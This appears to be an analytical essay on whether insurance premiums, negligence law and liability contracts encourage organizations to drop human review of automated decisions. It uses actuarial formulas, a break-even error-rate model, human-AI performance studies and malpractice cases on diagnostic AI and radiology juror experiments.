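# Do insurance and liability push organizations to remove human review of automated decisions?

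## How premiums and liability could count against human review

In human review of an automated decision, a person checks a system's output and can change it before it takes effect. For example, a loan officer might look over a credit model's refusal, a radiologist might read a scan that software has marked, or a caseworker might confirm a benefit payment that a program calculated. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, cite a count of more than forty US government policies that require human oversight of, or involvement in, algorithmic decisions.

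Liability law determines who must pay when a decision causes harm, and insurance replaces that uncertain cost with a regular premium. Liability and premiums both rise and fall with losses, which a human reviewer can reduce by correcting wrong outputs or increase by overturning right ones.

In its strongest form, the argument is that when a system makes fewer mistakes than the people who check it, reviewers with real power to overrule it will, over thousands of cases, introduce more errors than they correct. Those extra errors would lead to claims, and the insurer would charge more, whatever it thought of human judgment. A court would find that a reviewer who overruled a correct output had failed to take reasonable care, and contracts and statutes would make whoever had the final say liable. An organization that kept its reviewers would therefore pay their salaries, a higher premium and more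 damages. If it removed them for these reasons, it would not intend to weaken safety, and in ordinary cases it would not do so. But it would lose the people who might have stopped a failure unlike anything in its records.

Lobel (2024) argues in *Automation Rights* for a legal duty to deploy AI where it outperforms people and, in certain circumstances, a legal ban on human intervention. Crootof and colleagues knew of no such ban in 2023.

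Dropping reviewers also saves wages and time, so their removal alone proves little about insurance. Crootof and colleagues point out that where the law does not address human involvement, gains in speed and cost are enough to lead organizations to remove people. Attributing the change to insurance or liability requires identifying the premium, rule or contract that rewarded it. It also matters whether the organization removed the reviewer or kept nominal review, in which a person remains but lacks the time, information or authority to change an outcome.

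Pressure to remove human review can come from insurance premiums, the negligence standard, or the contract or rule that decides who pays. They do not always favor the same choice.

### The premium

A premium starts from the expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. A firm with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim and a 10% chance of a $20,000 claim has an expected loss of $12,000 a year. The Casualty Actuarial Society, the American professional body for actuaries in property and liability insurance, defines a rate as "an estimate of the expected value of future costs", including the costs of settling claims, administration and capital (CAS, 1988). It adds a charge for random variation around the expected cost and another for the chance that the estimate is systematically off. That last charge favors keeping human review for a while, because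 an insurer with little data on an unsupervised system has reason to charge for its uncertainty, even if the forecast of claims looks good.

The insurer then adjusts the price for the insured's own record. Actuaries give that record a credibility weight, *Z*, between 0 and 1, and estimate the loss as *Z* times the insured's own losses plus (1 − *Z*) times the average for similar firms. If a firm's losses are 30% below the average, a weight of 0.2 lowers its estimate by 6% and a weight of 0.8 lowers it by 24%. Larger firms generally get higher weights, so a large company that cut its claims by dropping reviewers would see most of the saving in its premium, and a small one hardly any.

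Workers' compensation, the American insurance for injuries on the job, uses a public formula to adjust premiums, although it is unrelated to automated decisions. The National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI) calculates the adjustment for most states. In simplified form, the adjustment is a factor equal to actual losses divided by expected losses, according to NCCI's *Basics of Experience Rating* (2020). A factor of 0.8 reduces a $100,000 premium to $80,000.

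The full method is less neutral. NCCI's *ABCs of Experience Rating* explains that the plan splits each loss at a set point, $18,000 in most states, and gives the part below that point more weight than the part above. The reasoning is that the cost of a given accident is largely chance, while the number of accidents predicts future ones. An employer with ten losses of $5,000 therefore gets a much higher factor than an employer with one loss of $50,000. The plan also counts each loss only up to a cap, $250,000 in NCCI's example. Losses enter the record late, so those from 2020 first affect the 2022 rate for a policy that renews each January. A reviewer who prevents a few large losses but causes many small ones would look worse on a record like this than in the company's accounts.

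An insurer can look beyond claims. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) models an underwriter that inspects training logs, emergency drills and staffing rosters to find out whether a professional firm still has people who can catch the machine's errors. If the insurer does not inspect and prices the whole profession as one class, firms that have kept those people subsidize firms that have not. In Bauer's worked scenario, the skilled firm keeps 49% of the gain from certifying its skill if the insurer inspects nothing, and 97% if the insurer audits fully. These numbers are assumptions in a theoretical model, and Bauer works for a compliance firm. Still, the model suggests that for premiums to favor human review, insurers have to check whether a firm's staff can do it.

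### The negligence standard

Negligence means falling below the standard of care, the conduct the law expects of a reasonable person or professional. The best-known formula for negligence comes from a dispute about whether a human attendant should have been at his post.

In January 1944, two men from a tug badly adjusted the lines holding the barge *Anna C* to a Manhattan pier. The barge drifted into a tanker, the tanker's propeller broke a hole in the barge, and it sank. The barge's attendant had been ashore for twenty-one hours without an excuse. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (*P*), the gravity of the injury (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if *B* < *PL*, meaning that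 the burden is less than the probability multiplied by the injury.

The court held the bargee's absence against the owner only for the sinking, because a bargee on board would have found the leak and called two nearby tugs with pumps. His absence did not count against the owner for the breakaway and the collision, because the tug's men would have ignored any protest from him. The owner therefore bore one third of the sinking damages and none of the collision damages. By that reasoning, a person whose objections nobody would heed prevents no harm, so his absence is not a fault and nominal review has no value as a precaution.

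Hand's inequality should compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. As a system improves, a reviewer has fewer errors to catch and prevents less harm, but still costs the same salary. At some point a firm can drop the reviewer without being negligent. That permits removal, but for liability to push firms toward it, the law would have to treat the override itself as the fault. Crootof and colleagues think this could happen where liability depends on a standard of performance that people are too slow and error-prone to meet. Their example is the argument of Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau that malpractice law could come to punish doctors who depart from a better machine's judgment.

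### The contract or rule that decides who pays

The maker of an automated system and the organization that uses it can have different incentives. Crootof and colleagues argue that as long as the law blames the person involved at the moment of harm, designers have a reason to keep a person there, even one with no effective means of changing the decision. They use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for this role, because the person absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. The organization using the system may have the opposite incentive. If its own employee approves each output, the organization tends to bear the loss. If the system decides alone, and the contract or product liability law (a maker's responsibility for harm from a defective product) holds the maker responsible, the loss may fall on the maker instead.

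European law leaves much of this open. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive from its work program in February 2025 and has not proposed a replacement. The revised Product Liability Directive remains, and member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026. It gives claimants disclosure rights and, in some technically complex cases, a presumption that the product was defective or caused the harm. The EU's AI Act also requires that a human be able to override a high-risk system, but a client or regulator can hardly verify from outside whether the human really can. The paper concludes that until late 2027, contracts will settle that question if anything does.

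### Approving, monitoring and auditing

Human review is one form of human oversight, in which people approve, monitor, correct or stop an automated system. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using a system for a given task. They would judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, roughly as an insurer would.

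A person can approve each decision (human in the loop), monitor the system with power to step in (on the loop), or audit its results afterwards (over the loop). Approval gives the most control over a single case but is the slowest, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Monitoring preserves speed but depends on the person's attention, which fades. Auditing scales well but usually finds harm to an individual only after the decision has taken effect.

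Auditors check decisions after they are made, so they cannot spoil a good one, and what they learn can lower the system's error rate later. An insurer might therefore welcome a company's move from human approval to audits. The company would give up human review, but people would still oversee the system.

### The break-even error rate

For a person who approves each decision, the point at which review stops helping is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the system's error rate, *r* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The errors that remain are those the reviewer misses, *p*(1 − *r*), plus those the reviewer creates, (1 − *p*)*f*. With review, then, the error rate is

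*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

This is lower than *p* only if *pr* > (1 − *p*)*f*, which rearranges to

*p* > *f* / (*r* + *f*).

Take a reviewer who catches 30% of errors and wrongly overturns 1% of correct outputs. The threshold is 0.01/0.31, or about 3.2%. Over 10,000 decisions the results look like this:

| System's error rate | Errors without review | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Errors with review |
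|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 150 | 95 | 445 |
| 2% | 200 | 60 | 98 | 238 |
| 1% | 100 | 30 | 99 | 169 |

At an error rate of 5%, review reduces errors to 4.45%. At 2%, the same reviewer, working just as well, raises them to 2.38%, because there are more right outputs to spoil and fewer wrong ones to catch. To avoid adding errors, a reviewer must be at least (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one, where *p* is the error rate before review. The reviewer in this example has a ratio of 30, while the minimum is 19 at an error rate of 5%, 49 at 2% and 999 at 0.1%.

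The formula counts errors regardless of their size, and accounting for size can reverse the result. Suppose each system error costs $100,000, each wrongful override costs $20,000, and every error leads to a claim. At an error rate of 2%, review prevents 60 of the larger losses and causes 98 of the smaller ones per 10,000 decisions. Claims rise from 200 to 238, but the total loss falls from $20 million to $15.96 million, a saving of $404 per decision. Under the Hand formula, a firm that could have provided review for less than $404 per decision would be negligent to omit it.

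Under a claims record like NCCI's, which splits each loss at $18,000, the same figures show the part of the losses below the split, which carries the most weight, rising by 19%, from $3.6 million to $4.28 million, while total losses fall by 20%. Whether the premium rises depends on how much weight the plan gives to the part above the split. Insurers don't have to price decision errors the way NCCI prices workplace injuries, but a claims record could quite possibly count against a reviewer whom a court would expect the firm to employ. The conflict is greater for rare losses large enough to exceed a cap or a policy limit, which is the most an insurer will pay under a policy.

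### What people add when they overrule a machine

The formula also takes *r* and *f* as given, but research on where they come from predates modern AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways to forecast outcomes such as a patient's recovery or a prisoner's return to crime. An expert can weigh the information mentally (the clinical method), or a fixed formula or table can combine it (the actuarial method). Meehl reviewed about twenty studies, and in nearly all of them the actuarial method did at least as well as the expert.

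Meehl also described the standard exception. A formula predicts from a professor's long habit that the professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that the professor has just broken a leg. The observer should overrule the formula, because a broken leg is decisive and too rare for the formula to include. Crootof and colleagues similarly remark that a human driver would steer around a kangaroo at night even without ever having seen one before. Such cases are the best argument for keeping someone who can intervene. But Meehl, with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, reported in *Science* in 1989 that clinicians who were free to depart from the formula saw more exceptions than there were and were less accurate as a result. In the terms used above, overruling the formula raises *r* when the exception is real and *f* when it is imagined.

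The largest test of the general question is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) draws 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports them as Hedges' *g*, a difference in performance measured in standard deviations. The combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). When the AI alone outperformed the person alone, adding the person lowered performance relative to the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). When the person was better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so most of the evidence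 concerns something close to human approval of each decision.

Whether human review reduces errors depends on how well the reviewer can tell good outputs from bad ones, not only on the system's error rate. In an experiment that the meta-analysis describes, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. Participants then classified pictures of birds, using the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy. People alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI 90%. Adding a person therefore raised the AI's 27% error rate to 31% in the first task and cut it to 10% in the second. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at the task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment.

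Those experiments mostly predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), an October update in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative systems and draws on 420 papers that AI agents found, read and coded. As before, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few experiments had tested the AI on its own, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. Results were better where people and AI divided the work.

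That last finding and a result from medicine suggest that the usual arrangement, in which a human reviewer has the last word, is as much at fault as the reviewer. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for some 2,100 written cases. Groups that pooled the answers of several doctors and several AI models were more accurate than doctors or models alone, because the two make different mistakes. Nobody in such a group has a veto, so an organization that considers only whether to keep or drop a reviewer with the last word may miss a better use of the same person.

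Experiments like these also last only hours or days, while a reviewer's job lasts years. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects reasons to expect *r* to fall over that time. People who approve one request after another stop reading them, and they accept suggestions because a machine made them. They also lose skills that they no longer practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, since the more the machine does, the less ready the operator is for its failures. The article is a position paper and does not measure how fast this happens. If the reviewer in the example comes to catch only 10% of errors and still overturns 1% of correct outputs, the formula's threshold rises from 3.2% to 9.1%. With a system that errs 5% of the time, a reviewer who used to reduce the total number of errors now increases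 it, and the firm's claims record gets worse although the machine has not changed.

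## Medical diagnosis: does malpractice law punish a doctor who overrules the machine?

A patient who sues over a wrong diagnosis must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this lapse more likely than not caused the injury. American courts generally compare the doctor with an average, competent physician in the same specialty. Once software can diagnose a disease better than that physician, a court may have to decide whether a competent doctor would have used it and whether one could have rejected its answer.

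Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, predicted that American malpractice law would favor the software. They assume a system that is more accurate than doctors to a statistically significant degree. It might miss disease less often, raise fewer false alarms, or both, without doing worse on either measure. Courts would come to treat the use of such a system as part of the standard of care, so a hospital that relied on its doctors alone would risk liability whenever they were wrong. A doctor who used the system but overruled it would be taking "a terrible malpractice risk". Hospitals would need fewer specialists in that kind of diagnosis, and fewer people would train for it. Diagnosis in that specialty would then depend on a single approach, a "diagnostic monoculture", with too few independent diagnoses to reveal its errors.

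### How a new device becomes the standard of care

Whether courts would require a proven system depends on how much weight they give to custom, meaning what most members of a trade already do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand considered a tug that sailed the Atlantic in 1928 without a working radio and so missed the storm warnings. Hand found the owner negligent even though only some owners had installed radios, because a radio was cheap and a whole trade can be slow to adopt a useful device. Some precautions, Hand wrote, are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

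American doctors long had more protection than tug owners. Courts tended to accept compliance with medical custom as a defense, and they compared a doctor only with others in the same or similar communities. The Supreme Court of Washington departed from this approach in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, but the court held that reasonable prudence required the test, which was cheap and could prevent serious damage. Critics attacked the decision, and no other court followed it directly. Still, deference to medical custom has been weakening since the 1970s. According to a count cited by Froomkin and colleagues, by 2009 courts in almost half the states judged doctors by what a reasonable doctor would do, even if most doctors did something else. In those states, good evidence that a system is better could be enough to require doctors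 to use it. Elsewhere, a doctor could probably wait until most colleagues were using it.

Courts have sometimes been quick to expect doctors to use a new technology. In 1910 a Washington court declined to treat the failure to take an X-ray as negligence in itself, after hearing testimony that doctors used X-rays only "as a matter of extreme care". By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could establish a case for negligence. Diagnostic software could spread even faster than X-rays did, because a clinic only needs to send its data to a remote computer.

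Changing the standard of care quickly does harm if the early evidence is wrong. Initial studies of electronic fetal monitoring, which tracks a baby's heartbeat during labor, suggested that it would halve deaths during birth and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined those predictions, but juries continued to find against doctors. A diagnostic system could similarly enter the standard of care because of early trials and stay there after later trials showed worse results.

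Malpractice law seems to influence which tools doctors use. Research that Froomkin and colleagues cite found that when states replaced a custom-based standard of care with a national standard of reasonableness, their doctors' use of new methods moved toward the national average. But the finding doesn't show that the law can remove doctors from diagnosis.

English courts defer more to the medical profession. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. The patient was severely injured by convulsions during electroconvulsive therapy, which doctors gave without relaxant drugs or physical restraint. The claim failed because doctors differed on whether to use these precautions. *Bolitho v City and Hackney HA* (1997) added that the supporting opinion must have a logical basis. In that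 case, a child died after doctors did not intubate, but the court found their reasoning defensible.

A doctor in England who overruled a diagnostic system could therefore defend the decision by showing that colleagues would have done the same for a logical reason. That defense has limits. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) notes that courts have used *Bolitho* to question doctors who left available diagnostic technology unused when there was a small chance of serious harm.

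### A system that beats doctors on average

Froomkin and colleagues had to assume that a superior system existed, but one now does for some tasks. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which uses AI to simulate a panel of doctors. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), existing medical AI usually receives all the symptoms and test results at once. MAI-DxO instead selects which questions to ask and which tests to order, and revises its hypotheses as the answers arrive.

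The researchers converted 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 emergency department admission records into interactive exercises. The preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025) describes how the journal cases work. The doctor or AI starts with a short summary and has to request everything else. An AI "gatekeeper" holds the full record and reveals a finding only in response to a specific question. Another AI system compares the final diagnosis with the documented one.

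| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard journal cases | 83.2% correct | 36.1% correct |
| Typical emergency cases | 80.3% correct | 46.8% correct |

These scores come from ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). On the journal cases, the physicians could consult textbooks and online references. Physicians without references scored 22%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

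Simulated cases leave out much of a doctor's work. The facts came from records clinicians had already compiled, so nobody had to examine a patient, notice that someone looked worse than the chart suggested, or draw out a symptom the patient had not thought to mention. The physicians also worked alone, without specialist colleagues. The percentage of correct diagnoses counts harmless and fatal mistakes equally, and the study did not establish what would have happened to patients. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO while physicians evaluate them independently.

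Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) describes an April study by Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess, also in *Science*, that included real emergency cases from the Boston hospital. An OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors. In early emergency cases, it gave the right diagnosis or a very close one about 67% of the time, compared with roughly 50% to 55% for physicians, according to a *Science* news report quoted in Human Progress' *AI is starting to beat doctors at making correct diagnoses*. The lead is smaller than in Microsoft's simulation, although the cases and the AI systems also differed.

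A system can be much better than doctors on average and still benefit from review. MAI-DxO got 19.7% of the emergency cases wrong. By the break-even formula, review improves its results if the reviewer is more than about four times as likely to overturn a wrong diagnosis as a right one. A doctor who caught 30% of the errors would help as long as they overturned no more than about 7% of the correct diagnoses. The scores above are for doctors and AI working separately, so they don't show whether real doctors would meet that threshold. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, adding a person tended to lower performance where the AI alone was better, which gives some reason to doubt that they would.

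### Why a doctor might stop overruling it

Once good practice includes using the system, a doctor who overrules it gives up a defense that following it would have provided. Froomkin and colleagues expect doctors who rely on the software to face less malpractice exposure, because they would be meeting the professional standard even when the diagnosis is wrong.

Suppose a doctor reviews 10,000 diagnoses from a system that errs as often as MAI-DxO did on the emergency cases, corrects 30% of its errors and overturns 1% of its correct answers. The doctor prevents 591 wrong diagnoses and causes about 80, so nearly nine in ten of these overrides are right. But the 591 patients have no reason to sue, while each of the 80 can show that the doctor rejected a correct diagnosis. If the doctor had let the 591 errors stand, the doctor could have defended against many of the resulting claims by saying that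 they followed the accepted system. A doctor concerned only with lawsuits would therefore stop overruling the system, although patients would be worse off.

Froomkin and colleagues note that false negatives are the errors most likely to lead to malpractice claims in radiology. A doctor would therefore risk more by dismissing a disease that the system had detected than by ordering a test that it had rated unnecessary.

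Agreeing with the system also carries some legal risk. Froomkin and colleagues think that a doctor who accepted a ludicrous diagnosis could be negligent, perhaps grossly so, and that a doctor who believes the system is wrong has a duty to step in. A patient might also argue that the system, however good on average, does badly with people like them, and that a human doctor would have caught the disease. These risks give doctors reason to stop obvious blunders. But when a doctor has a doubt and no proof, malpractice law would still favor going along with the machine, so much of the review would be nominal even though the hospital had kept its reviewer.

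### Berz's reply

Berz argues that better average performance cannot by itself create a legal duty. Negligence depends on what was reasonable for a particular patient, and a system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor in the case. It may also do worse for patients who are underrepresented in its training data, such as racial minorities and people with rare conditions. Berz cites research in which AI models in hospital settings missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. And if neither the doctor nor the court can tell how the system reached its answer, they have little basis for weighing its risks in that case.

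The comparison with the individual doctor is the weaker part of this reply. Berz also explains that the standard of care is objective. Courts do not lower it for a less able doctor, though they may expect more of one with special knowledge. An ordinary doctor therefore could not defend an override by pointing out that some specialists are better than the machine. The objection about explanations is harder to answer because it applies no matter how good the doctor is.

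Berz would recognize a duty to use a system only if regulators have approved it and it has been endorsed by a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England. Doctors would also have to be able to learn the system's purpose, data and limits beforehand. For a duty to follow a particular output, the doctor would also need to be able to find out, in clinical terms, what produced it.

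A score alone can mislead even trained people. In Berz's example, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a test detects 90% of cancers but wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, the test correctly flags 9 of the 10 with cancer and wrongly flags about 89 of the other 990. A woman who tests positive therefore has roughly a 9% chance of having cancer, but a doctor may tell her it is 90%. The right response is usually another test, and a doctor who orders one before diagnosing cancer is not overruling the machine.

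Once a system meets Berz's conditions, a doctor would be expected to use it or explain why not. The explanation might be that the system was unavailable, that the patient was unlike those it was designed for, or that the patient had made an informed refusal. Unease or anecdotes about past mistakes would not be enough. Berz and Froomkin both expect a doctor who departs from an accepted system to need a good reason. But Berz would let institutions decide whether to accept a system, and would protect a doctor who overrules an output for a reason that makes clinical sense.

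Berz also sees more danger in simply agreeing. If a system fails to flag a brain tumor and the doctor stops investigating, NICE's endorsement would count in the doctor's favor, but less so if the manual had warned against using the system for such patients or other evidence had pointed to a tumor. Berz wants doctors to record why they accepted, changed or set aside an output, because a court may draw its own conclusions from missing records. A reviewer who approves hundreds of outputs without looking at them would have little to record.

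Courts have settled neither account, so far as Berz's article shows. It cites no judgment on a doctor's failure to use medical AI or refusal to follow it, and concludes that doctors are currently under no general duty to follow AI recommendations. Its closest precedents concern clinical guidelines. In *Price v Cwm Taf University Health Board* (2019), for instance, the High Court looked for an explanation where a clinician had departed from established protocols. If NICE guidance endorsed a diagnostic system, a court might similarly look for an explanation where a doctor had overruled it.

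### A duty to use the system is not a duty to drop the doctor

If a court does decide that a competent hospital must use the system, the hospital can comply by adding it to what its doctors already do. Similarly, tugs still needed captains after *The T.J. Hooper* made radios necessary.

Dropping the doctor is permissible only after a further finding that the system alone performs at least as well as the system and the doctor together. Froomkin and colleagues argue that as long as the combination is better, it should become the standard of care unless courts consider it prohibitively expensive. Once the system alone performs as well, using it alone is enough. They thought the combination might be better at first because people and machines make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's account of pooled diagnoses supports that for groups, but not for a single doctor who makes the final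 decision.

A legal duty to remove the doctor's review would go further than *The T.J. Hooper* or *Helling*, which both faulted a defendant for leaving out a precaution. Patients usually sue over one decision. To challenge a hospital's review policy, a patient would have to show that its reviewers did more harm than good and that the hospital should have known. Even then, the hospital could restrict overrides instead of ending review. Berz suggests getting a second medical opinion when the doctor and the system disagree, which would probably prevent some bad overrides and keep many of the good ones.

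In the scenario that Froomkin and colleagues consider most likely, an oncologist who used to consult a radiologist or pathologist consults the software instead, and still treats the patient. The oncologist is less able than the specialist to judge whether the software is right. A hospital could therefore say truthfully that a doctor sees every diagnosis, even after removing the doctor best able to correct a wrong one.

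If machines also took over treatment, the law might move from malpractice to product liability, but Froomkin and colleagues think that is much further off.

### Wages and workload

A hospital might also remove human review to save money. Froomkin and colleagues concede that "if the price is right", economics could produce a very similar change without malpractice law. The median American radiologist earned about $400,000 in 2015, while software is expensive to build but probably cheap to run for one more patient. The hospital saves money only if it employs fewer specialists, because otherwise the software is an added cost.

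Froomkin and colleagues expect hospitals to have doctors check the software's diagnoses at first. Saving money would require each doctor to check more cases per day than they used to diagnose, until they had time for little more than a basic reality check. That could still catch absurd answers, but probably not subtle errors. The doctor's liability would stay the same. Froomkin and colleagues foresee that doctors would rebel, that their malpractice insurance would consume much of the savings, or that the software would become reliable enough for hospitals and insurers to force doctors out.

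In this sequence, the review gets worse because employers want to save on wages, and liability then makes the weakened reviewer expensive to keep. Afterwards, it would be hard to tell whether wage savings or liability had removed the doctor. As evidence that removal had already begun, Froomkin and colleagues quote a mother whose son applied for a university program in radiology technology and learned that it had closed for lack of jobs. The story is weak evidence for their argument because it concerns technicians and nothing in it suggests that malpractice law was the cause.

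### Errors that nobody would notice

A system trained on medical records can underestimate the danger of a condition if the patients in those records received good care. Froomkin and colleagues describe a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk because those in the records had survived more often, but they had done so because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. Clinicians knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and recognized the mistake.

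Doctors might miss a subtler error, especially as specialists retire and fewer replace them. If the software consistently misdiagnoses a set of symptoms and doctors act on its answer, every patient with those symptoms gets the same wrong treatment. Their poor results may look like the normal course of the disease, since no patients with those symptoms have been diagnosed differently and done better. Retraining the software on these records could then preserve the error. The problem would grow if a second system chose treatments based on the first one's diagnoses.

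Human review of every case is only one defense against this. Froomkin and colleagues observe that systems mostly learn from the judgments of expert panels, but that hospitals could in theory link scans and other diagnostic data to patients' later outcomes. These records would expose some errors even if nobody had overruled the software. They would reveal errors slowly for diseases that take years to appear, and someone would still have to notice the pattern and find a better diagnosis.

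Froomkin and colleagues propose changing the standard of care to require a doctor's meaningful participation in diagnosis. A hospital could then no longer meet the standard with software alone, even if the software scored higher. They admit that this would be expensive, because the hospital would pay for the machine and give up the savings from employing fewer doctors. The rule would also have to limit workloads. Otherwise, a hospital could save money by giving one doctor more diagnoses than anyone could review carefully.

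Keeping the doctor could also harm some patients. The doctor's review exists partly to protect future patients from errors the system might otherwise repeat, but a doctor who wrongly overrules a better system harms the current patient. Froomkin and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and call for rules that balance the interests of current and future patients. A rule that only protected the doctor from liability would leave the injured patient to bear the loss. Berz raises the possibility of no-fault compensation when responsibility for an AI-related injury is too hard to establish, and a similar fund could compensate patients harmed when a doctor reasonably but mistakenly overrules the system.

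## Radiology: juror experiments and cover for AI that works without a doctor

Froomkin and colleagues expected American malpractice law to punish doctors who overrule an accurate diagnostic system, but courts have had little chance to do so yet. Researchers in radiology and law have instead asked members of the public to judge invented cases, because most real ones settle in private or take years, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. They chose radiology because AI is better established there than in other specialties.

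### The penalty for overruling a correct AI

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published their first experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in a suit against a radiologist. The radiologist had missed a brain bleed in the case given to 652 participants and a cancer in the case given to the other 682. Each participant read one of five versions of the case, which differed only in the information about AI. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and the researchers counted a "no" as siding with the patient.

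Two versions included an error rate. A false omission rate of 1% means one in 100 scans the AI marks as clear contains the abnormality. A false discovery rate of 50% means half of the scans the AI flags are clear. The results below come from *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, published by the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

| What participants learned | Sided with patient, brain bleed | Sided with patient, cancer |
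|---|---|---|
| Nobody used AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, false omission rate 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, false discovery rate 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, the share of participants who sided against the radiologist was 16.6 percentage points higher when an AI had found the bleed than when there was no AI. An AI that had also missed the bleed made no statistically significant difference. The 16.6-point increase disappeared once participants knew that half of the AI's alarms were false. In the cancer case, the same information lowered the share by only 5.6 points, which could easily be chance with about 136 people in each group.

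In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to assume AI is never wrong, and that once they learn it can be wrong, they sympathize more with a radiologist who contradicts it.

The penalty supports Froomkin and colleagues' prediction that doctors would have a legal reason to defer to the machine. Grayson Baird, a co-author, told Penn State that the penalty for disagreeing is too high and that patients face anxiety, extra tests and higher bills as a result. If the AI finds nothing on a scan, agreeing with it doesn't hurt the radiologist and may help, provided jurors hear how rarely the AI misses anything.

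Earlier experiments on precision medicine by Kevin Tobia and colleagues also found potential jurors favorable to the use of AI, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*. Tobia and colleagues drew the hopeful conclusion that fear of liability need not slow the adoption of AI, but this is less hopeful for human review.

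The defense based on false alarms could weaken as systems improve, because a false discovery rate of 10% would help a radiologist's lawyer less than one of 50%. The experiment tested only one rate, so it doesn't show how quickly the defense would weaken. For rare diseases, the defense might last a long time. In Berz's breast cancer example, 89 of the 98 women the test flagged were healthy, a false discovery rate of 91%.

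### Reading the scan twice

The follow-up, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, examined how the radiologist worked. Its 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. Doctors then gave t-PA, a drug that makes bleeding worse, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

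In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then with it, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (about 53%) when the radiologist read it twice. If the number of readings made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance in about 2 of 10,000 experiments.

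AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that, before judging, participants learned that a radiologist must show the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use. That instruction did not mention AI or how many times to read a scan. The result for two readings was close to the 56.3% in the earlier experiment's version without AI, so the extra reading seems to have removed roughly the whole penalty for disagreeing with the AI.

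In the 2025 experiment, the verdict depended on whether the radiologist's answer matched the AI's, which discourages overrides. In the 2026 experiment, the radiologist contradicted a correct AI in both versions, and the verdict depended on how much work the radiologist had put into the answer. A hospital that wanted to protect itself in both situations would keep the radiologist, pay for a reading before the AI's result appeared, and hope that the radiologist rarely disagreed with the AI afterwards. It would have no reason to dismiss its radiologists, but they would still have an incentive to defer to the AI.

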